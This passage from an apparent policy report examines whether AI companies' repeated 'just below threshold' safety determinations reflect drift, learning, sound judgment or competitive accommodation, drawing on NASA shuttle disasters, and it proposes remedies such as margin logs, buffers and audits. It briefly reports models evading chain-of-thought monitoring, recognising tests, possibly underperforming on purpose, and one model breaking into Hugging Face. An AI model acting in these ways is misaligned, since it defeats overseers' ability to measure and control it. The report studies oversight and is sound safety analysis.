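Mowshowitz was less impressed by the safeguards. He called the measures for self-improvement "not nothing" but did not expect them to be enough when it mattered most. GPT-6.2 Astra was better than its predecessor at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests, and he complained that OpenAI seemed to have no plan to fix this. The model also showed more signs of knowing when it was in a test, which he thought made the results look better than they were. The new models had done about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but he argued that if models are getting better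 at recognizing tests, the same score means that OpenAI is losing ground.

He also worried about hidden ability in biology, where the scores had hardly changed. He doubted that GPT-6.2 Astra deserved a Critical rating there, but he was not confident. OpenAI can be candid about every threshold it thinks it has crossed and still miss one if its tests no longer elicit everything the model can do.

### Google DeepMind's alerts

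Google's cybersecurity alerts concerned the first critical level for "uplift", meaning help that would let people carry out much more harmful attacks than they otherwise could.

| Date | Model | Area of the alert | What Google concluded or did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jun 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Cybersecurity | Below the critical level, but later versions might reach it within months |
| Aug 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Added safeguards as a precaution |
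| Nov 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | Cybersecurity | Below the critical level |
| Feb 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Cybersecurity | More capable than Gemini 3 Pro, but still below the critical level |

Google followed its framework in responding to the first alert. It warned in its technical report on Gemini 2.5 that a revised model might soon reach the critical level, and it sped up its work on safeguards. It took a similar approach to Deep Think, a version of Gemini 2.5 that spends longer on hard problems. Google thought Deep Think had enough technical knowledge of some stages of making a weapon to set off the alert, and it added protections while continuing to assess the model.

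The cybersecurity alert became less useful as the models improved. By November 2025, Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of the 12 hard challenges in the test Google had been using. Any later model at least as capable would also reach the alert threshold, so another alert would provide no new information. The train drivers who met warning signals continuously had the same problem.

Google had built a harder set of challenges, and Gemini 3 Pro completed none of the 13 from start to finish. The new set was a better basis for the determination than the old test because it could still distinguish between models, but the result was fairly weak evidence on its own. A model that fails 13 similar challenges could still have a true success rate of up to about 21 percent, at the 95 percent confidence level. Counting only complete successes also leaves out partial progress, which matters because a skilled attacker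 may need help with only one stage.

A harder test can restore an early warning if the company attaches a new alert to it, at a score low enough to leave time to respond. If the company uses the test only to explain why the old alert does not matter, it can keep releasing models that set off that alert. To tell which is happening, an outsider would need to know what score on the harder test would lead Google to act. The Future of Life Institute notes that Google's 2025 framework describes its misuse levels qualitatively and does not explain in detail how Google set them.

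Readers can therefore see that Google noticed the alerts and that scores on the old test rose, but they cannot inspect the challenges, repeat the tests or calculate how close the models are to the critical level. Google's statement that Gemini 3.1 Pro was more capable than its predecessor but still below that level may well be correct, but Google has not published most of the evidence for it.

Google handled Gemini 4 Argon more cautiously. According to Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026), the company announced on 30 September that it would release its most powerful model only to a limited group for the time being. Two weeks later, Dragan and Popa (2026) presented Google's approach to the model's safety and security in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*.

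A restricted release does more to limit misuse than another round of tests, and it has a commercial cost. Argon's restricted release shows that Google was willing to change a release over safety, which a series of "not reached" determinations could not show. It does not by itself show that Argon had reached a critical capability level, because Google can also restrict a model as a precaution.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) also covers more than scores. Along with the critical levels for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, it covers independent testing, a trusted-access program called Fairwind, and whether the model recognized tests or deliberately underperformed on them. Checking for deliberate underperformance is especially important because Google has so often based its determinations on what a model failed to do.

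## Drift, learning or correct judgment

There are at least four possible explanations when a company repeatedly releases models that score just under a threshold. The company's standard may have slipped without anyone noticing, or the company may have learned that its old standard was wrong. The models may really have been below the threshold. The company may also have knowingly accepted more risk to keep up with its competitors. The explanation may vary between companies, or even between decisions at the same company.

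### Four explanations

Normalization can happen even when everyone is careful. As tests saturate, each determination rests on weaker evidence than the last, and the people who make it remember that the previous release caused no visible harm. After a few models, they accept a case they would once have rejected, while believing that their standard hasn't changed. If this is happening, we would expect the evidence to get weaker as the models get stronger, and the company to keep issuing warnings that no longer change what it does.

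Learning can lead to the same releases for a good reason. The first safety frameworks set rules for systems that nobody had built, so some of the rules were likely to be wrong. Anthropic originally required stronger safeguards for models that reached a set level of ability to copy themselves and adapt without human help. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company decided in October 2024 that reaching this level should prompt more testing and did not call for the stronger safeguards. A company that is learning should be able to say what it found out, and its discoveries should sometimes make the rules stricter.

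A company can sincerely believe it is learning and be wrong. Vaughan told Columbia Magazine that NASA's engineers would work out what had gone wrong on a flight and "fix it so it didn't happen again". Because the shuttle kept coming back, the engineers thought that their fixes worked and that they were learning, but a safe return was a weak test of whether they understood the seals.

The companies may also have been right, and steady progress may explain the close results. If so, independent testers would usually agree with them. METR did, with some uncertainty, when it thought Mythos 5.2 was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research. The companies would also declare a crossing soon after their models passed the threshold.

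In deliberate accommodation, people know they are lowering the standard. Barkett and colleagues contrast normalization with the "amoral calculator" model, in which managers weigh the advantages and disadvantages of violating a safety norm and violate it if the advantages are greater. According to The Field Guide's summary of Vaughan's 1996 book *The Challenger Launch Decision*, her central argument refuted this explanation of the accident.

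But accommodation isn't necessarily amoral, since a company may sincerely fear leaving the lead to less careful rivals. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an Anthropic executive who saw no sense in making "unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz thought it more honest to drop a commitment openly than to keep it on paper and silently break it later.

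Accommodation and normalization should lead a company to behave differently if competition eases. A company that knowingly accepted more risk should tighten its standard when its rivals do, because it still knows the standard is looser than it would prefer, while one that has come to see the risk as normal would see no reason to. In its policy, Anthropic promises to match its competitors if it has strong evidence that all those with highly capable models have contained the risk of catastrophe, and to delay its own models if necessary. Keeping that promise when it required a real sacrifice would be evidence against normalization.

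Testimony from insiders could also help. Barkett and colleagues suggest putting the public accounts of safety researchers who left AI companies between 2024 and 2026 on the same timeline as policy revisions and competitive events. They write that several of these accounts describe standards eroding as releases passed without visible harm. However, people who leave over safety are not typical of the staff, and if they noticed the decline and protested against it, not everyone had come to accept it.

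The four explanations also predict different results for checks that outsiders could make:

| Explanation | When the rules change | When a model crosses | When someone retests old models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normalization | Practice may loosen while the rules stay the same | The company finds reasons to call it below | Later rule-outs fail more often than earlier ones |
| Learning | After new safety information | The company declares it | Some rule-outs fail, and the company corrects its methods |
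| Correct judgment | Rarely, and with little effect on decisions | The company declares it promptly | Rule-outs hold up |
| Accommodation | After competitors' moves | The company declares it if that costs little | Some rule-outs fail, as insiders expected |

### When the rules change

Barkett and colleagues propose judging policy revisions by their timing. Revisions that follow new safety information suggest learning, while those that follow competitive events, such as a rival's release, suggest normalization. The researchers also expect normalization to make policy wording more permissive and to entrench provisions that adjust the rules to competition. They expect companies that are learning to qualify or strengthen their thresholds.

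OpenAI's August 2026 announcement looks like learning on this test because OpenAI cited safety information, the Hugging Face breach and early evidence that Astra might have reached Critical. But *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains. If the report is right, OpenAI promised stricter rules within weeks of breaking up the team that assessed catastrophic risks, and someone who looked only at policy revisions would miss that.

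Anthropic's February 2026 revision is harder to classify because the company gave several kinds of reasons for it. One was new safety information. Anthropic described a "zone of ambiguity" in biology. Its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those tests did not show that the risk was high either. The company supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous, partly because more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. Its other reasons were a political climate hostile to regulation and the difficulty of meeting the strictest requirements alone, which have more to do with competition and cost.

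The safety information did not clearly favor looser commitments. A company that can no longer show that a risk is low could equally require stronger safeguards, and Anthropic says it applied the relevant safeguards in such cases. Barkett and colleagues would count the new policy's provisions about competitors as a sign of normalization, but some of these provisions require more caution. For example, if Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match a highly capable model, it must delay that model until it can make a strong argument that the risk is contained.

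Developers sometimes revise a standard without a new discovery or a rival's move to prompt it. In May 2025, Anthropic narrowed the security standard in its stricter ASL-3 safeguards to exclude theft by sophisticated insiders. It argued that few employees could steal a model and that the main danger came from large numbers of users getting around its safeguards. That may be right, but Anthropic made the change just before it first activated ASL-3 that month.

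In July 2026, Anthropic revised its threshold for automated research so that a large speedup from AI tools would not count as a crossing if other factors slowed research enough to keep overall progress constant. The exclusion makes sense for a threshold intended to catch self-reinforcing progress. But Anthropic adopted it a week before the cutoff date for a risk report that put the company close to the threshold. Under Barkett and colleagues' predictions, the change could count as learning, because it added a qualification to the threshold, or as normalization, because it made the wording more permissive.

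A company's own model approaching a threshold is both safety information and a commercial problem, so the timing of a revision cannot show which one the company was responding to. Timing also proves little when events are frequent. If competitors release an important model every three weeks on average, at random times, about 76 percent of revisions will come within 30 days after a release even if companies ignore their rivals.

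Clear evidence that a company rewrote a rule in response to a competitor would also be better evidence of accommodation than of normalization, because the change would be deliberate. Normalization may leave the written rules unchanged. NASA's specification still prohibited foam debris while managers relaxed the labels and deadlines, so checking the specification for revisions would have missed the problem.

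The test also depends on complete records. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Mowshowitz warned that OpenAI's list of its 2025 changes to the framework was incomplete. He also complained that the revision downgraded or excluded key areas of risk.

### Whether companies declare crossings

A company whose standard has drifted may keep finding reasons to place its models below the threshold. OpenAI shows the least sign of this, since it has declared crossings in all three of its risk areas. Google did not declare a crossing in response to any of its four alerts between June 2025 and February 2026, although it added safeguards after the alert for Deep Think.

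Anthropic's record is mixed. Zinner reports that the company declared its threshold for AI research met in a securities filing on 10 November 2026, after writing in an earlier version that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. The day before, Anthropic had written in its system card for Mythos 5.2 that the model did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Both statements can be true, because the system card is about one model and the filing is about the company's expected progress, but they make it hard to tell whether the run of findings below the threshold has ended. Because companies can be sued for misleading investors, the filing may also reflect legal caution as well as a judgment about safety.

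A declaration is weak evidence if it changes little. Anthropic made its declaration after turning some of its most demanding measures into recommendations for the industry. OpenAI's rating of Astra as Critical is stronger evidence because the company had paused some work on Astra and accepted restrictions that made the product worse for some customers.

The lack of a declaration is also ambiguous, because a company whose models are below the threshold has nothing to declare. Mowshowitz predicts in *Anthropic Risk Report* that companies will find a way around a threshold when crossing it seems harmless. If he is right, companies will pass this test only in the clear cases, and normalization is most likely in the close ones.

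### Whether results bunch below the threshold

If a company keeps adjusting its tests or its interpretation until a model passes, results should cluster just below the threshold, with few just above it. Researchers look for a similar pattern in scientific journals, where too many barely statistically significant results suggest that authors adjusted their analyses to get them.

Some models will score just under a threshold even when nothing is wrong, so we need to know how many to expect. If scores rise by 3 points per model and "close" means within 6 points below the threshold, about two models should be close before one crosses it. If six are close, either progress has slowed or something is holding the scores down. A separate measure of ability that doesn't trigger safeguards could help show which.

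Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research changed during its long run of findings that its models were just under it. Had the threshold stayed the same, the run would look suspicious, because models should not stay near one threshold for long if the company's progress is accelerating, as METR found. From March 2025, Anthropic had separate levels for automating a junior researcher's work and for dramatically speeding up AI progress. The current policy has a single threshold, which is met either by models that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or by a doubling of the pace of AI progress that is plausibly due in large part to automation.

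The later models therefore faced a much higher threshold than the earlier ones, which could explain why the run lasted so long. Raising a threshold can itself be a form of drift. However, Anthropic used to require a safety argument once a model could do a junior researcher's job, and it now requires a similar one under a separate threshold for AI systems that could carry out sabotage.

Not all of the scores Anthropic published fall below its cutoffs. On the test of small research projects, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 both scored just above the cutoff. A company manipulating its scores would probably not have published these two results. But Anthropic then relied on other evidence to rule the capability out, so any bias is more likely to be in how it interpreted the results.

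The result closest to its threshold was Anthropic's estimate of how much AI sped up its research. In the public version of its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic put the speed-up at less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the central estimate in the private version was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's main indicators. The measurements were too uncertain to distinguish 1.97 from 2, and METR suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

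One such estimate cannot establish a pattern, and outsiders often lack the numbers to look for one. Anthropic has a biological threshold for models that could replace the rare experts needed to develop new weapons. In September 2026, it judged "with some uncertainty" that Mythos 5.1 fell short of that threshold. For Mythos 5.2, it had teams of experts work on difficult scenarios with the model's help. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5, but they gave no team's report more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz agreed that the model had not crossed the threshold but asked what higher number would have counted as crossing it, and without an answer nobody can tell how close the result was.

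### Whether old rule-outs hold up

Testers could also retest old models with better methods to see whether the company judged them correctly. A few mistakes would not prove much. If a company ruled out a dangerous capability nine times, each time with 95 percent confidence and with independent errors, there would be a 37 percent chance that at least one judgment was wrong. If normalization had occurred, later judgments should be wrong more often than earlier ones, and more often than the company's stated confidence allows.

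To be fair, the retest has to use the threshold that applied when the company judged the model. If the model can do more with software tools that did not exist then, the original judgment may still have been reasonable. But companies should answer for improvements they said they had considered. When Anthropic surveyed its staff about Opus 4.6 in February 2026, it asked them to assume three months of improvements to tools, so a retest with the tools available that May would have been fair.

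A retest may be better at disproving a finding that a model lacks a dangerous capability than at confirming it. METR used some of its hardest software tasks and still could not set an upper limit on what Mythos 5 could do. Even if a model fails a hard new test, it may have abilities that the test missed.

So far, public evidence only partly substitutes for such retests. The rule-out for Opus 4.6 held up when METR considered its own tests and months of public use. But after METR got much greater access to Anthropic's data, it judged it plausible that the company's July 2026 models had crossed the threshold. If normalization is occurring, later rule-outs should hold up less well, but two cases are too few to show a trend, and Anthropic changed the threshold between them. METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers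 and Anthropic's were very uncertain.

OpenAI learned that one of its judgments was wrong without any retest, when a model it had underestimated broke into Hugging Face.

Judgments about safeguards can also be wrong. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the company's report of that name, Anthropic retroactively raised its risk rating for chemical and biological threats that do not involve new weapons after finding an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the automated filters that block dangerous requests. The new rating was no higher than "low". Anthropic disclosed the gap and corrected its assessment, as a company that was learning would, but its earlier rating had relied on protection that was partly missing.

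### Judging the pattern after a disaster

A more general objection is that people recognize normalization of deviance only because they know the outcome. This would be hindsight bias, the tendency to think an event was more predictable than it was once we know that it happened. The memos about O-rings stood out after the Challenger disaster because everyone knew which part had failed, but before the launch they were among many documents about many parts.

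*Normalization of deviance* (2025), a blog post, recommends looking at events from the participants' point of view, but adds that the danger is sometimes obvious to them at the time. Boisjoly wrote his warning in July 1985, six months before the accident, so hindsight cannot explain it.

AI has had no comparable disaster to look back on. People who know the shuttle story risk treating every score just under a threshold as a warning of a disaster like Challenger.

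Investigators mostly study organizations that had accidents, which creates a problem beyond hindsight bias. Suppose 1,000 organizations do dangerous work, ten have a disaster, and eight of those ten had tolerated recurring anomalies. To judge whether tolerating anomalies is dangerous, we also need to know how many of the other 990 did the same.

| Organizations that tolerated anomalies | Disasters among them | Disasters among the rest | What tolerating anomalies did to the risk |
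|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 8 of 400 (2%) | 2 of 600 (0.3%) | Six times higher |
| 800 | 8 of 800 (1%) | 2 of 200 (1%) | No difference |

An investigator who studied only the ten disasters would see the same evidence in both cases. Even in the first case, 98 percent of the organizations that tolerated anomalies had no disaster.

Nobody has this count for real organizations. Barkett and colleagues chose their three disasters because investigators had documented them thoroughly, and they point out that organizations without a disaster withhold the records such research needs. AI companies are a partial exception because they publish test results, policy revisions and some outside reviews while nothing has gone badly wrong. Researchers can therefore record now which companies seem to be drifting, and later count how many of them had a disaster and how many did not.

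The best reply to the objection is that a decision process can be unsound whatever its outcome. A drunk driver who gets home safely still drove dangerously. On the eve of Challenger's launch, people looked for a temperature effect only among flights with O-ring damage, and Columbia's engineers assessed the foam strike with a model that had been tested only on much smaller pieces. Someone could have identified both mistakes beforehand, and they would still have been mistakes if the crews had survived. METR applied the same principle when it accepted Anthropic's conclusion about Opus 4.6 but found the evidence in the company's report inadequate.

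This reply justifies criticizing a company's reasoning before anything goes wrong, but it does not show how likely a disaster is. Critics also have to say in advance what good reasoning would look like. If they treat a quick release as a sign of drift and a long delay as an empty gesture, nothing a company does could count as evidence against drift.

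## Practices meant to stop the drift

Companies can adopt rules that make it harder for a standard to slip unnoticed. NASA tried this after it lost the shuttle Columbia, but later worked around some of its own reforms.

### NASA's independent engineers

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board thought that the people who had to keep the shuttle flying should not also decide how much damage was acceptable. Warwick quoted board member Stephen Turcotte as saying, "The programme should not be deciding its own margins." The board's *Recommendations* called for an independent technical authority, funded directly by headquarters and with no responsibility for cost or schedule. Only this authority could set or waive technical standards. It would also decide what counted as an anomaly, so shuttle managers could not have classified the foam strike of October 2002 as something less serious.

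NASA set up such an authority. A panel NASA convened to check its progress found that the agency had completed 12 of the 15 improvements the Board required before the next flight (Kestenbaum, 2005). But seven of the panel's 26 members added a long critique.

In *NASA Return to Flight Task Group Final Report*, seven members of the group (Crippen, Daniel and colleagues, 2005) found that NASA was still using flight history to justify risk. For example, it had decided not to deal with possible ice damage to doors on the orbiter because earlier flights had not suffered critical damage there. The tank project had also listed its unmet requirements in a "Verification Limitations Document" so that it would not need waivers. An authority that controls waivers has little control over exceptions that engineers record under another name. NASA had encouraged its staff to speak up, but the seven members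 thought that "not many more were listening".

The seven acknowledged that they had the advantage of hindsight about NASA's decisions since the accident, but they wrote before the shuttle flew again in July 2005. During that launch, a one-pound piece of foam broke off the tank but missed the orbiter.

### The launch of STS-121

NASA removed the part of the tank that had shed the foam. Engineers were still worried about the ice-frost ramps, the foam over 37 metal fittings on the tank. A new ramp design failed in wind-tunnel tests, so managers decided to fly the next mission, STS-121, with the old design.

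According to *Officials tell reporters about 'no-go' shuttle launch votes* (Harwood, 2006), the largest piece known to have come off these ramps weighed about 0.09 pounds. Computer models suggested that a piece of up to 0.2 pounds could break off and, in the worst case, cause catastrophic damage. Engineers rated the hazard "probable/catastrophic", meaning they thought such damage was probable over about 100 flights. No shuttle had ever flown with a hazard that NASA formally classified as an unacceptable risk.

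At the readiness review in June 2006, NASA's head of safety, Bryan O'Connor, and its chief engineer, Chris Scolese, voted against launching. Michael Griffin, the agency's administrator, approved the launch anyway. O'Connor and Scolese wrote their objections on the flight certificate by hand, but added that they would not contest the decision, because the crew could wait on the space station for rescue if foam damaged the orbiter. However, a rescue shuttle would have launched with the same foam ramps and faced the same risk.

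The process worked better than it had before Columbia. Managers kept the hazard at the top of the risk chart, and the shuttle program manager, Wayne Hale, considered it too serious to accept on his own authority. Griffin attended the review and heard the objections himself, whereas the O-ring problem had reached headquarters in 1985 as a short entry in a briefing.

But Griffin still argued from past success. In SpaceRef's *NASA STS-121 Post Flight Readiness Review Briefing (Transcript)* (2006), he points out that the ramps had not destroyed a shuttle in 114 flights, and doubts that they would "probably" do so in the next 16. However, the engineers' rating covered about 100 flights, and the record was consistent with it. If the risk were 1 percent per flight, the chance of a disaster within 100 flights would be 63 percent, but the chance of 114 flights without one would still be 32 percent.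 Griffin did acknowledge that the models predicted more foam loss than NASA had seen, and he called the mismatch a "red flag" that engineers did not understand the foam.

Griffin also described the views of the safety and engineering offices as "advice". Their independence helped keep the risk visible but did not let them stop the flight. Discovery returned safely, but one safe flight is weak evidence that he was right.

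NASA's reforms did not prevent similar problems in a later program. Boeing's Starliner capsule had thruster failures on both of its uncrewed test flights. NASA accepted the risk of more failures without resolving the overheating that caused the earlier ones, and launched two astronauts in June 2024. Five thrusters failed as the capsule approached the space station, and for a time it could not move forward.

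The Space Review's *We failed them* (2026) describes the investigation that followed. Some staff felt NASA had to show the capsule was unsafe, when Boeing should have had to show it was safe. One interviewee compared opposing the majority to "pushing a rock uphill". The earlier thruster failures were on record before the crew launched, though the investigators had the benefit of hindsight. NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, complained that investigations of the earlier flights had sometimes accepted a fault as an "unexplained anomaly" (NASASpaceflight, 2026).

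### Keeping the original standard in view

A company can guard against drift by comparing each model with the company's original standard as well as with the last model it approved. The Columbia Board made a similar recommendation after NASA and its contractor created a separate category called "processing debris". It told them to return to the industry's usual definition of "foreign object debris" and called such alternatives "statistically deceptive".

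An AI company that rewrites a threshold could judge its next few models under both the old and new versions. For automated research, Anthropic would report whether each model could replace a junior researcher, which was the old threshold, and whether it met the newer, higher one. Readers could then see whether the change had affected a decision.

The original standard may be wrong or impossible to meet. Crippen and colleagues thought NASA had set itself such a standard when it promised to carry out all of the Board's recommendations without first working out whether it could. When the work proved difficult, some requirements became "goals", and people began to accept a "best effort". A company should therefore be able to correct a bad standard, but it should keep publishing results under the old one long enough for outsiders to judge the correction.

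### Margin logs and buffers

A margin log records how far each model fell short of a threshold, how uncertain the measurement was and what the company did in response. For the four invented models that scored 48, 52, 55 and 58 against a threshold of 60, the log would show margins of 12, 8, 5 and 2. A reader who saw all four entries could tell that the next model would probably cross the threshold, which the fourth model's pass would not show on its own.

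The nuclear industry has a comparable practice in the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Accident Sequence Precursor Program, which studies reactor events that could have led to serious accidents. The National Academies' *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004) reports on a workshop that considered what other industries could learn from the program. One speaker warned that many types of near miss go unreported.

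A count of near misses can also mislead. Georgetown University's *U.S. Airlines Learning from Accident Close Calls, But They Can Try Harder* reports that in one month, aircraft on the ground came within three seconds of a possible collision 21 times at Atlanta's airport and five times at Memphis's. But aircraft crossed paths much less often at Memphis, so its rate was more than three times as high. Even the rate does not show whether an airport is dangerous or good at handling aircraft close together. A margin log needs similar context, such as how hard the testers tried to draw out the model's full ability.

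The log becomes less useful when a company replaces a saturated test. If one model solves 11 of 12 old challenges and the next solves none of 13 new ones, nobody can tell from those scores whether the margin grew or shrank. The company can fix this by running the older model on the new test too. OpenAI published scores for both GPT-6 Astra and its predecessor on a new biology test, and the scores were almost identical.

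With a buffer, the company acts before a model reaches the threshold. The buffer has to be wide enough to cover errors in the test and any progress before the next assessment. In the invented example, the standard error was 3 points and scores rose by about 3.3 points per model. To be 95 percent confident that the next model will also be below 60, the company should allow about 5 points for chance error and 3.3 for progress, and act once a model scores about 52. If weak elicitation might hide another 3 points, it should act at about 49. Either way, the second model would trigger the response, giving the company two more releases to prepare than if it waited for the fourth.

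*Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, by Collman, Rogero and Brewer, criticizes early-warning tests of this kind. It reviews company frameworks from 2023 to early 2025 and finds that Google's framework made no allowance for tests that miss a dangerous ability. A model can cross the threshold without setting off the alert if its ability jumps suddenly or its testers fail to elicit it.

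A buffer also fails if reaching it changes nothing, as happened with NASA's launch constraint on the O-rings. The safest response is to apply the stronger safeguards while people are still arguing about whether the model has crossed the threshold, so that they are already in place if it has. OpenAI did this with ChatGPT agent, and Anthropic did much the same when it met its standard for automated research early.

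### Rule-outs that expire

A finding that a model lacks a dangerous capability can become outdated even if the model stays the same, because someone may build better tools for it. In *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues recommend that auditors state the assumptions behind each finding and that the finding lapse automatically when an important assumption no longer holds. A company could apply the same rule to its own findings. For example, a finding might lapse after six months, or as soon as new software lets the model work unaided for much longer. The company would then apply the stronger safeguards until it had made a new case that the model lacks the capability.

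Attaching conditions to approvals would have helped with the space shuttle's O-rings. If the review before mission 41-C had accepted erosion only while the primary rings sealed, its approval would have lapsed after gas slipped past a ring on 41-D. Officials could not then have cited that approval in 1985 to justify flying after worse damage.

The Columbia Board proposed an expiry date for the whole shuttle, which NASA would have to recertify to fly beyond 2010. The government decided to retire the shuttle that year instead, and Griffin cited the retirement date as a reason to accept more risk to the program. Deadlines can therefore add to the pressure to proceed. Renewals can also become a formality. And if a rule-out lapses after a developer has published a model's weights, the developer can no longer add safeguards to other people's copies.

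### Dissent and the burden of proof

Barkett and colleagues recommend that companies record safety objections, answer them in writing and refer them to someone outside the chain of managers who want to release the model. A manager who has to explain in writing why weaker evidence is good enough will find it harder to lower the standard without noticing. If Anthropic had used this practice in its survey about Opus 4.6 and had each of the five staff it contacted again write down why they changed or clarified their answer, METR would not have had to rely on summaries of the conversations.

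Written dissent is of little use if managers then describe the outcome as a consensus. After the STS-121 review, NASA's head of space operations, Bill Gerstenmaier, acknowledged the two votes against launching but told reporters that "really no one objects with the decision to fly". Some objections are also never recorded. Rodney Rocha never sent his angriest email about Columbia. A company can reduce this problem by asking everyone in a review to write down their main doubt before the discussion starts.

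Barkett and colleagues propose releasing models in stages and requiring positive evidence of safety before each stage. This is meant to keep the burden of proof on those who want to proceed, and it would stop a company from releasing a model just because nobody could prove it was dangerous.

The main objection is that some evidence comes only from use. Griffin argued that NASA had to fly the shuttle to learn more about the foam, and AI developers can likewise say that they learn from releases. A small first release partly meets this objection, since it provides some evidence while exposing fewer people to the risk. But it won't reveal much about rare attacks. When tests have saturated, a company may be unable to show that its model lacks a dangerous capability, however safe the model is. It can then argue instead that its safeguards are strong enough, and reviewers should examine that argument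 as critically as they would have examined a claim that the model lacks the capability.

### Getting people to notice near misses

All of these practices require people to recognize a near miss as a warning. In the experiments described earlier, people often treated one as a success, but later research suggests that organizations can change this.

*Using organizational messages to improve the recognition of near-miss events on projects* (Dillon, Tinsley and Rogers, 2014) reports three studies with business students and with NASA managers and contractors. Participants examined near misses more critically after subtle messages that emphasized accountability, the project's importance or caution about risk.

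*Organizational Correctives for Improving Recognition of Near-Miss Events* examined NASA's records of anomalies on uncrewed missions. Staff reported more near misses when NASA emphasized safety more and when a project had higher stakes. The records alone can't rule out other causes, but in laboratory experiments, both factors also helped people tell near misses from successes. The experiments don't show that a safety message still works after staff have heard it for years.

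Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley (2016), in *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near‐Misses*, analyzed US airline data from 1990 to 2007. Airlines improved after their own accidents, other airlines' accidents, and near misses in which the danger was obvious, but not after near misses without clear signs of serious danger. Madsen explained that airlines learn from near misses in recognized categories that have caused accidents before.

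No model scoring just under a biological threshold has caused a known disaster, so companies may pay little attention to a shrinking margin in biology even if they learn readily from an incident like the Hugging Face breach. They could describe in advance the accident that each threshold is meant to prevent, so that a close score calls to mind a specific danger.

### Outside auditors

People who were not involved in earlier releases may more easily notice that a company is accepting weaker evidence. Brundage and colleagues propose giving independent experts secure access to confidential information so they can check AI companies' safety claims. The auditors would choose their own criteria, test the models, and examine how the company makes decisions and uses its models internally.

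One auditing proposal describes four levels of assurance. The first matches the best current practice and is recommended for all frontier developers. The second, a near-term goal for the leading companies, requires auditors to have more access and rely less on what the company says. The third and fourth are not yet feasible. At the fourth level, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company.

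METR's reviews of Anthropic are the best evidence that such access matters, because METR questioned the company's August determination after seeing extensive internal data.

Auditors can drift too, as Boeing's regulator did, and an auditor who depends on an AI company for income has another reason to be lenient. To reduce this risk, Brundage and colleagues would require auditors to disclose financial ties and wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs. They would also prevent companies from shopping for a favorable auditor and create a body to audit the auditors. Auditors should still compare each model with the original standard, because if they compare it only with last year's audit, they could repeat the company's mistake.

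### What three state laws require

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, makes it harder for developers to change a threshold quietly. According to the AI Safety Newsletter's *California's SB-53 Passes the Legislature*, developers must publish their capability thresholds, review their frameworks every year and publish any changes within 30 days. For each new frontier model, they must also publish a report that includes an assessment of catastrophic risks. Large developers send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of risk from internal use, which could alert the state to a result just under a threshold before the public can use the model.

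However, the law does not set the thresholds. An analysis for the California State Assembly called the law a "very light-touch approach" that relies on transparency. Developers have to report critical safety incidents, but a score just under a threshold does not count as one.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. The fine for a first violation is at most $1 million, which is less than 0.2 percent of such a company's revenue. Faster reports will help after an escape or an attack, but they won't show that a model's scores are getting closer to a dangerous-capability threshold.

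Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes Illinois's SB 315 as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. Audits could reveal that a company was requiring less evidence with each new model. But if auditors check only whether the company followed its own framework, they may miss normalization of deviance, which can happen even when everyone follows the rules.

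### The problem of false alarms

Stricter triggers will produce more false alarms, which people also learn to ignore. Barkett and colleagues explain that operators at Three Mile Island had handled routine anomalies informally because their organization could not keep treating every one as a possible crisis. A company that reacted to every close score as an emergency might start handling close scores informally too.

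In an invented example, a company tests 100 models, ten of which are over a threshold. A sensitive trigger catches nine of them but also goes off for 30 safe models, so only 23 percent of its alarms are real. A less sensitive trigger catches seven and goes off for five safe models, so 58 percent of its alarms are real. Staff will trust the second trigger more, but it misses three dangerous models instead of one. Collman and colleagues want companies to say publicly what balance they have chosen between false alarms and missed models.

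An alert set below a threshold is meant to warn that a model is close, so it is not a false alarm if the model turns out to be under the threshold. Such alerts are also fairly rare: Google reported four between June 2025 and February 2026, which left time to investigate each one. The bigger problem is an alert that every new model sets off, as happened with Google's older cybersecurity test. If Google attaches a new alert to a harder test, it should choose the score that triggers it before testing the next model.

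Companies can also make their response stricter as a model's score gets closer to the threshold. A first alert might lead only to more testing and early work on safeguards, while a score within the test's margin of error of the threshold would lead the company to restrict the release. If the company fixes these steps in advance, it will take them even when nobody feels alarmed.

Some alarms will still go off often. If most of the alerts telling OpenAI's staff to pause work are false, for example, staff may get used to dismissing them, so someone outside the team should regularly recheck a sample of the dismissals.
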